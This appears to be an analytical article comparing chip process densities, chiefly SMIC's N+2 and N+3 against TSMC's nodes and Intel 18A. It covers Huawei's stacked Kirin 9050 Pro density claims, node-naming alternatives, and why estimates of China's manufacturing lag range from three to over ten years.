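Foundries usually advertise density as a multiple of their previous process. TSMC claimed that N5 had 1.7 to 1.84 times the logic density of N7. Analysts multiplied known N7 densities by such ratios and arrived at about 171 million transistors per mm² for N5. That figure circulated for years, but Angstronomics measured 137.6 million.

The two figures differ because TSMC laid out the same Arm processor core, the Cortex-A72, on both processes and compared the areas instead of using Bohr's formula. A designer can make a core smaller by accepting a lower clock speed, so the same core can have a range of areas on each process, and the foundry chooses which ones to compare.

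Angstronomics concedes that this method is closer to real use, since it includes the wiring of a complete core. But it points out that Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, had 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 million per mm². That is close to the Bohr figure and well below 171 million. Bohr distrusted whole-chip averages, and Angstronomics says only that, for phone processors, they have tended to track the formula. Still, several other N5 chips also fell short of 171 million.

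SMIC appears much further behind if we use the advertised density of TSMC's N5 instead of the measured density. N5 is 21% denser than SMIC's N+3 by the measured figure and 51% denser by the advertised one. Comparing a teardown of a SMIC chip with TSMC's marketing would therefore more than double the gap.

TSMC still advertises density gains from one process to another. Material from the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip-technology conference, lists TSMC's A16 process as up to 10% denser than its N2P, benchmarked on an Arm core.

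The choice of cell library can reverse the ranking. On TSMC's N5, high-density cells have two fins per transistor and high-performance cells have three. The extra fin lets a transistor drive more current, so the circuit switches faster, but it takes more area. Angstronomics calculates that N5's high-performance cells reach 92.3 million transistors per mm². That is about the same as N+2 and 19% below N+3.

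Published densities usually refer to the high-density library, so they are an upper limit for chips that also use less dense cells. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor that TSMC makes on an N5-family process, averages around 92 million transistors per square millimetre. The Kirin 9030 seems to use only two-fin cells, so its published density is probably closer to what the designers used. TSMC's newer N3 process can alternate rows with different numbers of fins, so it has no single cell height to put into the formula. Ahmad and Wagner list this as one of the formula's limits.

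Bohr's formula also leaves out SRAM, the memory used for caches, which takes up a large share of many processors. Bohr wanted chipmakers to report SRAM cell size separately because the ratio of memory to logic varies widely between chips.

SRAM has recently shrunk much more slowly than logic. According to SemiWiki, the high-density memory cell on TSMC's N3E process takes up 0.021 µm², the same as on N5. Logic density rose from 137.6 million transistors per mm² on N5 to 215 million on N3E, by Angstronomics' calculation. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the memory cell on SMIC's N+3 process takes up 0.0260 µm². That would make N3E only 24% denser than N+3 in memory, compared with about 90% in logic. TSMC has since begun to shrink the memory cell again with its N2 process.

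SMIC's progress in memory is also smaller than it appears. Its SRAM cells shrank by about 19% between N+2 and N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner note that N+2's cells were unusually large for a 7 nm-class process, so part of the gain was catching up with other processes in that class. They estimated the N+3 figure from a larger, eight-transistor cell that they measured. The figure also excludes supporting circuits, which bring the achieved density in the Kirin 9030's largest cache down to about two-thirds of the theoretical maximum.

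### The comparison with Intel 18A

SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the high-density library of Intel's 18A, which puts 18A at about 183 million transistors per mm², or 61% above N+3. Yet N+3 has the tighter pitch in the lowest wiring layer, M0, at 32.5 nm compared with Intel's 36 nm. If M0 pitch set the scale of the whole process, N+3 would be about 23% denser than 18A, since (36/32.5)² ≈ 1.23. The 38% and 61% figures describe the same gap, and readers commenting on James's article argued over which was the fair way to put it.

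M0 pitch is a poor guide to transistor density because M0 wires are short segments that mostly connect transistors within a single cell. Density depends on the height of the cell, which depends on the number of M0 wires running through it as well as their pitch. SMIC cut the M0 pitch by 19% between N+2 and N+3 but fitted five M0 signal wires between the power lines instead of four, so the cell height fell by only 9.5%. Similarly, when TSMC moved from N7 to N5, the M0 pitch fell by 30%, from 40 to 28 nm, but the cell height fell by only 12.5%, again with five wires in place of four.

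The headlines that ranked SMIC's N+3 ahead of Intel's 18A also compared N+3's tightest pitch with a relaxed pitch on 18A. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, slightly tighter than N+3's. Intel's newest processors use a looser pitch, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute partly to heavy use of high-performance cells.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked the coverage, saying it was like comparing a twelve-cylinder engine with a four-cylinder one by weight. The analogy is fair for wire pitch, but SMIC's density is a separate result. Reaching N6's density without EUV was a real achievement, as Tom's Hardware's more measured *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* says.

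### Equal density and unequal performance

Processes with the same density can produce chips of very different quality. Samsung's 4LPE process has a Bohr density of 136.5 million, less than 1% below TSMC's N5. Yet Angstronomics judged that Samsung had caught up only in density, not in performance or power. The Bohr formula doesn't account for the voltage a transistor needs, the current it delivers or the resistance of its wires.

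Huawei's Kirin 9030 shows how large the difference can be in a finished product. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W. Apple's low-power core does integer calculations 20% faster on 1 W, according to Ahmad and Wagner, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt. This gap reflects both the newer TSMC processes used to make Apple's chips and Apple's better core designs.

Separating the effects of design and process requires breaking down a processor's speed, which is the work it does in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design of the core. Clock frequency also depends on the design, but the process largely determines how much voltage, and therefore power, a given frequency requires.

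Apple's M1, a 2020 processor that TSMC made on N5, is a useful comparison because its fast core also draws about 4.5 W. Ahmad and Wagner report that this core is 57% faster than Huawei's on integer work and does 35% more work per cycle. That implies a clock frequency only 16% higher (1.57 / 1.35), so most of the gap comes from work per cycle. Apple's recent M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's core and does 60% more work per cycle. That implies a clock frequency about 69% higher, so frequency accounts for slightly more of this gap than work per cycle does.

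This calculation probably understates the effect of the process. A denser and more efficient process lets designers build wider cores with larger caches, which do more work per cycle. Ahmad and Wagner argue that Huawei has matched the per-cycle performance of older high-end cores despite having fewer transistors to work with. They place its prime core near Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. A cleaner test would run the same core on N+3 and N6 and measure the power at each frequency. Ahmad and Wagner's two chips don't allow this because the Helio G99 has Arm cores and the Kirin has Huawei's own.

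The smaller cores in the Kirin 9030 are further evidence that a chip's efficiency is an unreliable measure of its process. The smallest and middle cores both moved from N+2 to N+3, but the smallest became 45% more efficient at integer work, while the middle core became 7% less efficient because its power use rose faster than its speed. Neither could hold its rated maximum frequency, which may indicate a problem with heat, power or stability.

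Higher density did bring a clear benefit in graphics. Each of the Kirin's graphics units shrank by about 28%, even with new hardware for ray tracing, a technique for simulating light. Huawei fitted six units instead of four into an area only about 10% larger. The graphics processor ran 70% and 79% faster than its predecessor in two standard tests, more than the 67% that the extra units and an 11% higher clock would predict. Current Qualcomm and MediaTek flagship chips are still 2.4 to 3.2 times faster.

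### Huawei's stacked chips

Huawei has proposed measuring progress by time instead of transistor size. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, argues that shrinking transistors now brings smaller returns and that the cost per transistor has stopped falling at the most advanced nodes. He Tingbo presented the theory in May 2026 as the "Tau Scaling Law". Tau (τ) is the time a system takes to switch transistors, move signals and process data, and the aim is to shorten it at every level from a single transistor to a data centre.

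Ahmad and Wagner say that other companies call this approach system-technology co-optimisation. Huawei's own history supports their reading. Yicai Global's *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore’s Law in Chip Industry* reports that Huawei says it mass-produced 381 chips on the principle in the six years before it announced the law. Tau depends on the design of the whole system as well as the fab, so it can't rank SMIC's process against TSMC's.

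Huawei's density claims come from a related technique called LogicFolding. It divides a block of circuitry between two chips and bonds them face to face with millions of tiny connections. Short vertical wires replace some of the long ones across the chip, so signals arrive sooner and the chip needs fewer circuits to boost them.

The first product, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to figures from Huawei's paper reported by TrendForce, a market research firm. This is a 53.5% gain, which early reports rounded to 55%. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, describes the gain as an improvement at the same process node, so by Huawei's own account it is not evidence of a new node.

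Neither of Huawei's numbers is a Bohr density. Its starting figure of 155 million transistors per mm² is 37% higher than the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the same process. Huawei might have included cache, where transistors sit closer together, but that would explain only part of the difference. The arrays in the Kirin 9030's largest cache hold about 160 million memory-cell transistors per mm². Most of the chip would have to be cache for the average to reach 155 million, so Huawei evidently counts in some other way.

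Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per mm² also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one die, which IT之家 gives as about 121 mm². The chip therefore uses roughly 241 mm² of silicon. Averaged over both layers, the density is 119 million per mm², 23% lower than in the previous chip. One likely reason is that SMIC reportedly made the lower die on the older N+2 process.

It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has folded. Huawei told the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times that the design stacks logic units in layers, like a two-storey apartment (*Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). But the teardown that Bùi describes found an arrangement similar to AMD's 3D V-Cache, which puts extra cache above or below an ordinary processor. Ahmad and Wagner had distinguished LogicFolding from V-Cache because LogicFolding splits the logic itself.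 If the lower die holds mainly cache and external connections, much of the gain in density comes from moving memory to a second die.

These differences in counting have led to a misleading comparison with Intel. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) equates Huawei's figure of 238 million with the density of Intel's 18A. If the ratio between Huawei's count and the Bohr density is the same as for the Kirin 9030, 238 million corresponds to a Bohr density of about 174 million. Huawei's chip would then be slightly less dense with two layers of SMIC silicon than 18A is with one, at 183 million. This conversion is rough because the newer chip may have a different mix of logic and cache.

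Huawei aims to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner rescaled its roadmap to start from the Bohr density of N+3, which puts Huawei at 215 million transistors per mm² by 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They think such a jump in one year implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or much finer patterning with DUV. They also applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks an N2 die on an N3P one, and got 460 million in 2026. Huawei's 2031 target is therefore about 36% below what AMD's suppliers can do five years earlier.

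Density per package is useful to a phone maker, which has limited room on a circuit board. But it is a poor measure of a fab's progress, because a company can raise it by adding layers without improving the process, and the fab still has to make every layer.

Stacking may also improve speed and power use. 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reports figures Huawei published in November 2026, including a 12.7% higher maximum processor frequency. That would raise the prime core from 2.75 GHz to about 3.1 GHz, still far from the roughly 5 GHz Huawei plans for 2031. Any such gain comes at least partly from the packaging, so an analyst who attributed it to SMIC's process would overstate the fab's progress.

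The power figures are harder to interpret. In September, Li and others reported that Huawei had cut power by 66% in the AI unit, 58% in the graphics unit and 41% in the fast processor cores. The November figures for the same units are gains in energy efficiency of 66%, 45% and 41%. Even the matching numbers are different claims, because a 66% cut in power for the same work nearly triples efficiency, whereas a 66% gain in efficiency cuts power by only 40%. Huawei may have tested under different conditions, or someone may have confused the two quantities. Independent measurements would be a better basis than either set for judging the chip.

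### Alternatives to node names

Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes two replacements for node names that engineers proposed around 2020. In one, Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who led an industry roadmap, suggested stating gate pitch (G), metal pitch (M) and the number of transistor tiers (T). The roadmap's 5 nm process becomes G48M36T1.

This GMT metric would replace an arbitrary name with lengths that a laboratory can check, and it would show when a manufacturer had added a layer. An ordinary N+3 chip would be labelled T1 and the Kirin 9050 Pro would be labelled T2, although a single pair of pitches could not describe two dies made with different processes.

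But GMT would have the same problem as the 18A headline, because it includes metal pitch and leaves out cell height. With M0 pitch, N+3 would be G57M32.5T1 and N6 would be G57M40T1. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch then makes N+3 appear 23% denser than N6, while the Bohr formula gives 5%. With the pitch of M2, the layer that carries signals between cells, both processes would be G57M40T1. Anyone applying GMT to SMIC's processes would have to specify the wiring layer first.

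The other proposal, LMC, came from a group of academics and industry researchers that included Philip Wong, a Stanford professor who was also a vice president at TSMC. LMC describes a whole computing system by the density of its logic, its main memory and the connections between them. The best published values at the time were 260 million logic transistors, 200 million memory cells and 12,000 connections per mm², written as [260M, 200M, 12K]. The group wanted numbers that rise with progress and have no natural end, partly because it worried that shrinking node numbers made the field look finished to students.

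LMC counts everything stacked above a square millimetre, so both of Huawei's layers would count, but so would TSMC's and AMD's stacks. The proposal includes no method for counting logic transistors, which is the main difficulty with Huawei's figures. LMC would also make it harder to tell what Chinese fabs can do, because the memory part of the score would depend on whose chips Huawei had bought. The Kirin 9030 phones that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained memory from Samsung, and some had memory from the Chinese firm CXMT.

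Several companies doubted that any such scheme could work. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, preferred an imperfect agreed metric to node branding but said no single number could measure how good a node is. He thought customers also want things other than density, such as performance. A vice president at the memory maker Micron said cost per bit was still the most important measure for memory.

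Arm gave up on a single metric and now measures the density of whole functional blocks, such as processor cores, in finished designs. This method avoids assumptions about the width of a flip-flop and includes the effects of wiring, but it requires nearly the same block on both processes. Huawei's middle core nearly meets this condition for N+2 and N+3. Its area is 22% smaller on N+3, which is equivalent to a 28% rise in density. The formula gives a 22% rise in density, but part of the core's gain probably comes from layout.

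## The lag in years, generations and density, 1986 to 2026

Analysts state how far SMIC trails TSMC in years, in generations or as a ratio of densities:

calendar lag = date the follower reaches a level of technology − date the leader first reached it

generation gap = number of full nodes the leader has introduced since the one that matches the follower's best

density ratio = leader's best density ÷ follower's best density at the same date

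The calendar lag is measured at a given level of technology, so SMIC's lag at 7 nm is fixed once it has reached 7 nm. The generation gap and the density ratio are measured at a given date, and can change when either company introduces a new process.

If the leader kept a steady pace, an analyst could calculate any of these from another. Suppose it introduces a node every T years, and each node multiplies density by r. Then:

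generation gap ≈ calendar lag ÷ T

density ratio ≈ r^(generation gap)

GAO's figures from 2002 imply that a generation took 1.5 to 2 years (T) and multiplied density by 1.93 (r). A four-year lag then meant 2 to 2.7 generations and a density ratio between 3.7 and 5.8. TSMC's last three steps, from N7 to N2, took about seven and a half years and multiplied density by about 2.7 in total. That makes T about 2.5 years and r about 1.4, so a four-year lag now means 1.6 generations and a density ratio of 1.7. Converting today's lag from years to generations at the 2002 rate would therefore overstate the gap.

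### Choosing the dates and the matching node

TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018, about a year after it started risk production, the trial runs that come before volume production. SMIC's arrival at 7 nm has several possible dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chip Sector Is Five Generations Behind the World*, SMIC was about to start 7 nm-class production in 2020. MinerVa said mass production of its mining chip began in July 2021, TechInsights identified that chip in July 2022, and Huawei put SMIC's N+2 into a phone in August 2023. Counting from April 2018, a 2020 start would give a lag of less than three years, and the three later dates give lags of 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3 years.

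SMIC's lag at 7 nm is about three years if the mining chip counts and about five if it doesn't. The Hoover Institution wrote that, as of 2022, SMIC had generally not produced chips below 10 nm commercially, with a mining chip as the exception. On that view, SMIC reached 7 nm with the Huawei phone, since N+1 and N+2 both match N7. An analyst who accepts any working product that a customer bought would date it to 2021 instead.

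The 5.3-year figure also includes the delay between starting production and selling a phone. A wafer spends about two months in the fab alone, according to a 2008 GAO estimate. Apple's first phones with an N7 chip went on sale in September 2018, five months after volume production began. Measured between the dates the phones went on sale, the lag falls to 4.9 years.

The generation gap can change by a whole node for the same reason. TSMC announced volume production of N3 in December 2022, but the first phone with an N3 chip, Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, went on sale in late September 2023, about three weeks after Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Between the two launches, SMIC was one generation behind TSMC if measured by phones on sale and two if measured by volume production.

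N+3 raises a harder problem, because people disagree about which TSMC node it matches. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compares it to improved 7 nm processes and gives N7 as the example. Ahmad and Wagner match it to N6. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) calls it a 5 nm-class node and a full generation ahead of N+2. The Mate 80 phones that contain it came out in November 2025, which gives these lags:

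| TSMC node matched to N+3 | Start of TSMC's volume production | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | April 2018 | 7.6 years |
| N7+ | second quarter of 2019 | 6.5 years |
| N5 | second quarter of 2020 | 5.5 years |
| N6 | fourth quarter of 2020 | 5.0 years |

SMIC's lag is longer when it is matched to N5 than to N6, although matching it to a more advanced node should shorten the lag. This is because TSMC introduced N6 after N5, as an improvement for customers staying with 7 nm designs. The calendar lag requires the date when TSMC first reached a given level of technology, and N6 was introduced after TSMC had already reached that level.

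N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, is a better match. TSMC claimed it was 15% to 20% denser than N7, or roughly 104 to 109 million transistors per mm². That range includes N6's 107.7 million and is slightly below N+3's 113.4 million. If the matching node must be at least as dense as N+3, the first TSMC node that certainly qualifies is N5. The lag is then 5.5 to 6.5 years, slightly longer than the popular figure of five years.

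Huawei's own phones show a similar lag. Ahmad and Wagner write that Huawei was the only customer for N7+. TSMC made the Kirin 990 in Huawei's Mate 30 Pro on an EUV node, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (2026). That phone came out in late 2019, so Huawei needed about six years to get the same logic density from a Chinese fab.

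### GAO's feature sizes, 1986 to 2008

Nodes were easier to match when their names still roughly described a length. GAO's 2002 report compared the smallest features that fabs in China and the United States could make, and its 2008 report updated the comparison. The generation gaps below come from the formula based on a 28% shrink, and each density ratio is the square of the ratio of feature sizes.

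| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Generation gap | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 73 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In the first five rows, the gap widened until the mid-1990s, and all of the net narrowing took place in the six or seven years after that. GAO summarised these rows by saying that the gap had narrowed rapidly since 1986. Its 2008 report more accurately dated the rapid narrowing from 1994.

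GAO also said the gap in years fell from between 7 and 10 to 2 or less. It doesn't explain how it converted generations to years, but five generations at 1.5 to 2 years each would give 7.5 to 10 years. The dates for each feature size provide a rough check. American fabs were at 0.35 micron in 1994–95 and Chinese fabs in 1999, a lag of four or five years. For 0.18 micron, the years are 1999 and 2001, a lag of two years. These are years for which GAO had data, and the fabs may have reached these sizes earlier.

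The Chinese figure for 2001 rested on very few factories. Of the eight newest fabs GAO listed, only SMIC's worked at 0.18 micron. Two others had a minimum of 0.25 micron, and the rest ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. SMIC was barely two years old, and GAO gave only its planned output. Manufacturing experts told GAO that engineers could tune equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron to make features of 0.18 to 0.13 micron, though GAO noted that falling yields eventually make such tuning uneconomic. If the American frontier was also 0.18 micron, as the Naval Research Laboratory's expert believed, there was no gap.

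GAO compared Chinese fabs with American fabs and with the chips in American weapons. The F-22 fighter, then in preproduction testing, used an Intel processor with 0.8 micron features, at least four generations older than what China could make. A gap of one or two generations in the most advanced commercial chips was therefore a poor measure of the chips available to either military.

In July 2008, GAO found SMIC producing at 65 nm and American companies at 45 nm. GAO called the gap one generation, or about one to two years. But Intel had begun shipping 65 nm processors around the end of 2005, so the lag in years was longer than GAO's estimate unless SMIC had reached 65 nm well before GAO's visit. SMIC had licensed IBM's 45 nm technology in December 2007 but didn't expect to sell chips made with it before 2009.

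The same report shows that a country's best fab can be unrepresentative of its chip industry. It cites 2006 estimates from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, that only about 7% of the chips made in China were within one generation of the frontier. Another 82% of production capacity was four to seven generations behind.

These two shares seem to be measured against different frontiers. SEMI's 7% covers processes at 90 nm and below, and 90 nm is one generation behind 65 nm. Its 82% covers 500 to 180 nm, which is seven to four generations behind 45 nm. If both are measured against 45 nm, 90 nm chips were two generations behind, so fewer than 7% of Chinese chips were within one generation of the frontier.

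A small share at the frontier is also normal. The Hoover Institution notes that less than 5% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2019 was for nodes below 10 nm. Most customers don't need the newest process, and in 2002 GAO reported that 87% of Chinese demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or larger. The 7% figure would be more informative beside the equivalent figure for Taiwan or the United States, but GAO didn't give one.

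### SMIC at 28 nm and 14 nm

SMIC did not keep up with the pace that GAO described. TSMC announced volume production at 28 nm in October 2011. SMIC announced in August 2015 that it was mass-producing phone processors for Qualcomm at 28 nm, a calendar lag of 3.8 years. TSMC had begun volume production at 16 nm only weeks before. Since 20 nm came between 28 nm and 16 nm, SMIC was two generations behind by node name.

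Counting TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes as two generations overstates the difference in density between them. The 16 nm process replaced flat transistors with fins but kept almost the same wiring, so circuits shrank very little. Analysts count the two processes as one generation if they go by density and as two if they go by transistor design. This choice affects every count of generations that spans 20 nm, including one of the best-known published estimates.

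SMIC reported its first revenue from 14 nm in the last quarter of 2019. This was its first process with FinFET transistors and is usually matched to TSMC's 16 nm, which puts SMIC 4.3 calendar years behind TSMC. It was about five years behind Intel, which had shipped 14 nm processors since late 2014.

The choice of leader also affects the longer series. GAO compared China with the United States and took part of its data from Intel, which was ahead of TSMC in 2008 but fell behind about a decade later. A chart that joins GAO's figures to a modern comparison of SMIC and TSMC therefore switches leaders partway through, which may explain part of any change in the lag around that point.

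Even so, the lag was clearly longer in 2015 and 2019 than the one or two years GAO reported in 2008. Most of that increase came before the Dutch government stopped the sale of an EUV machine in 2019.

### SMIC and TSMC from 2019 to 2026

The next table gives the dates and densities needed for all three measures. The years for N7, N7+, N5 and N+2 come from Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*, and the months and quarters for TSMC's nodes come from the company's own announcements. The date for N+1 comes from MinerVa, and the dates for N+2 and N+3 are the launch dates of Huawei's phones. The density for the N3 generation is that of N3E, TSMC's revised version of N3.

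| Process | Date | Bohr density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | April 2018 | 90.6 |
| TSMC N7+ | second quarter of 2019 | about 104–109 |
| SMIC 14 nm | fourth quarter of 2019 | about 29 |
| TSMC N5 | second quarter of 2020 | 137.6 |
| TSMC N6 | fourth quarter of 2020 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+1 | July 2021 | close to N7 |
| TSMC N3 | December 2022 | 215 (N3E) |
| SMIC N+2 | August 2023 | 92.8 |
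| TSMC N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 245 |
| SMIC N+3 | November 2025 | 113.4 |

Three of these densities are rough. The 29 million for SMIC's 14 nm is the figure commonly quoted for TSMC's 16 nm, and using it assumes the two processes were equally dense. Tom's Hardware says only that the density of SMIC's first 7 nm-class process is similar to N7's.

The N2 figure comes from a subtraction. Ahmad and Wagner calculated a density of 460.2 million for an AMD processor that stacks an N2 die on an N3P die. N3P is a slightly denser relative of N3E. If they simply added the densities of the two layers, subtracting N3E's 215 million leaves 245 million for N2. Allowing for N3P's extra density would lower that to about 236 million. TSMC's advertised gain of at least 15% over N3E gives about 247 million, so the estimate is probably right to within 5%, though both calculations depend partly on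 TSMC's claims.

From these figures, the three measures at each SMIC step are:

| SMIC step | Calendar lag | TSMC's best node then | Generation gap | Density ratio | Doublings in GAO's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm, late 2019 | 4.3 years | N7+ | 2 | about 3.7 | 2.0 |
| N+1, July 2021 | 3.3 years | N5 | 1 | about 1.5 | 0.6 |
| N+2, August 2023 | 5.3 years | N3 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| N+3, November 2025 | 5.0 years (N6) or 6.5 (N7+) | N2 | 3 | about 2.2 | 1.2 |

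The last column converts the density ratio into generations as GAO defined them in 2002, when each step multiplied density by 1.93:

generations = ln(density ratio) ÷ ln(1.93)

All three measures show SMIC catching up quickly between late 2019 and July 2021, when it went from 14 nm to a 7 nm-class process without a 10 nm node in between, and then losing ground up to 2023. The 5.3-year lag for N+2 is measured at the same level that SMIC had first reached with N+1, so part of the increase reflects the stricter standard of a phone chip. But TSMC had also introduced N3 in the meantime, and the density ratio rose from about 1.5 to 2.3 without any change of standard.

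The three measures of lag diverge at N+3. SMIC went from two generations behind TSMC to three, because TSMC introduced N2 while N+3 is still a 7 nm-class process. SMIC narrowed the density gap slightly, because N+3 is 22% denser than N+2 while N2 is only about 14% denser than N3E. The calendar lag rose or fell depending on which TSMC process N+3 is matched with. With N7+, the better match, it rose by more than a year.

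Counting only whole nodes exaggerates the change. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* places N+3 between 7 nm and 5 nm and says it isn't a real generational leap. On a logarithmic scale of density, N+3 is a little over halfway from N7 to N5:

ln(113.4 ÷ 90.6) ÷ ln(137.6 ÷ 90.6) = 0.54

That gives a gap of about 2.5 nodes instead of 3. The gap would be 2 if N+3 belonged to the 5 nm class, as Design & Reuse says, but N+3 is 18% less dense than N5.

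SMIC's density gap in late 2025 was 1.2 of GAO's generations, surprisingly close to the 1.1 in 2008. The comparison is loose, since the 2008 figure uses node names and the later one uses measured cells. But it suggests that a good part of the growth in the generation count, from one to three, comes from TSMC's newer nodes each adding less density than earlier ones did.

Slower progress at the frontier also explains why a lag of about six years amounts to a density ratio of only 2.2. TSMC increased density by a factor of about 2.7 between April 2018 and late 2025, equivalent to doubling it every 5.3 years. At that rate, a ratio of 2.2 corresponds to a lag of roughly six years, consistent with the 5.5 to 6.5 years calculated from the dates.

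As of October 2026, outsiders had identified no SMIC process newer than N+3. The Bulgarian news report *КМГ* (24 Chasa, 2026) says that the basic model of Huawei's new Mate 90 still has the Kirin 9030, the chip TechInsights traced to N+3. The table leaves out Huawei's two-layer density of 238 million for the top model's chip. Including it would make China appear to have nearly caught up with N2.

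TSMC reached N5's density in the second quarter of 2020. SMIC had not matched it by October 2026, so its calendar lag at that density will be more than six years when it gets there. Patel and colleagues forecast a 5 nm process with more than 130 million transistors per mm², which would have kept the lag to between 5 and 6.5 years. SMIC's N+3 fell about 13% short of that forecast density.

### Why published estimates run from three years to more than ten

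In the second half of 2024, published estimates of China's lag ranged from three to fifteen years. SMIC's most advanced known process was N+2 throughout that period, so the range reflects differences in what people were counting rather than progress by SMIC.

The lowest estimate, three years, comes from comparing finished chips. Techanalye, a Japanese teardown firm, found that a Huawei processor from 2024 was similar in size and performance to the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process and Huawei used in a 2021 phone. Three years is a fair estimate of how far behind a Huawei phone was, but it understates SMIC's lag, because SMIC made the newer chip on a less dense process and Huawei's designers made up some of the difference.

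Other product comparisons also give short lags. In 2023, Patel and colleagues put the Kirin 9000S level with Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old. One of their tests largely removed the effect of design, because the Kirin and a 2022 Qualcomm chip contained the same small Arm core. That core ran at about the same speed and power on SMIC's N+2 as on Samsung's 4 nm-class process. They attributed this partly to Samsung's yield problems, and still put SMIC "a handful years" behind TSMC. Measuring against Samsung instead of TSMC would therefore have made China's lag look much shorter.

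SMIC and Huawei have since fallen further behind by this kind of measure. Ahmad and Wagner compare the Kirin 9030 Pro to Android flagships that were three years old. The two teams used different tests, so the increase in the lag from one or two years to three is only approximate.

The estimates in the middle of the range come from the dates on which each company began using a process. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put China about five years behind in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic. Evertiq's *China is 5 years behind global chip leaders, says report* presents this as the gap between TSMC and SMIC and cites SMIC's 7 nm production for the Mate 60. Tom's Hardware counts from TSMC's N7 in 2018 to SMIC's N+2 in 2023 and gets a lag of five years and two process nodes,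 which matches the table above.

ITIF's press release, *China's Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results, New Report Finds* (2024), puts China's lag at two to five years in most parts of the industry and about two years in logic chip design. The two-year figure covers design, so it does not measure how far SMIC lags in manufacturing.

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, put the lag at five to six years in December 2024. According to Taiwan News, he based this on Huawei's latest phone chip, which used a process TSMC had introduced in 2018. The six years from 2018 to his remark are the age of the technology, which rises by a year every year until SMIC introduces something better. SMIC's lag behind TSMC in reaching the 2018 process stayed at about five years.

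Miller then converted six years into three generations, using the rule that computing power doubles every two years. By then, TSMC had introduced only two full nodes since N7 (N5 and N3). The rule fits density even less well, since three doublings would make TSMC's best process eight times as dense as N+2, but N3E is only 2.3 times as dense. Taiwan News also reports that the Huawei chip had about a third of the computing power of TSMC's, which is closer to one and a half doublings.

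Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node* gives a lag of eight years, using the same method as Miller's six-year figure but with a forecast end date. TSMC's 7 nm process appeared in 2018, and Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei's AI chips to stay at 7 nm until 2026. The article also dates SMIC's first 7 nm chips to 2021, so its dates also support a lag of three years.

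Estimates above ten years rely on a forecast of how long China would take to catch up, as well as on past dates. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads Taiwan's National Science Council, was answering a question about the Japanese estimate of three years when he told legislators that the gap might be more than ten. He argued that TSMC was moving to 2 nm while its Chinese peer could barely produce 7 nm chips, according to a Tom's Hardware article citing the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. TSMC took about seven and a half years to go from N7 to N2, so an estimate of more than ten requires assuming that SMIC would take longer over the same steps. That is plausible for a company without EUV, but the article gives no calculation to support it.

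Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, similarly told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that the ban on exporting EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. His estimate is for the effect of lacking one type of machine, so it doesn't contradict ITIF's estimate of five years for a process that TSMC also launched without EUV. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, so Fouquet knows better than most how hard they are to copy, but he also has a commercial interest in how governments judge the ban.

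Gerald Yin, chief executive of the Chinese chip-tool maker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, probably counted his "five generations" from the most advanced process the controls permitted. Tom's Hardware, which takes his estimate from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, says the controls "effectively" limited China to 28 nm and older processes. The steps from 28 nm to 16/14, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm make five, if 20 nm doesn't count as a separate generation. SMIC had already made 7 nm-class mining chips when he gave the estimate, and 7 nm is two nodes behind TSMC's 3 nm.

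The article's claim that the controls set China back by at least a decade also fits this reading, because TSMC started 28 nm production in 2011. The article also puts SMIC two or three generations behind in 2020. Measured from 14 nm, SMIC's best process at the time, the gap was two nodes while N7 was TSMC's best and three once N5 entered volume production that spring. Much of the increase to Yin's five generations three years later, roughly double the 2020 figure, comes from measuring from the best process SMIC could freely buy tools for instead of from SMIC's best process.

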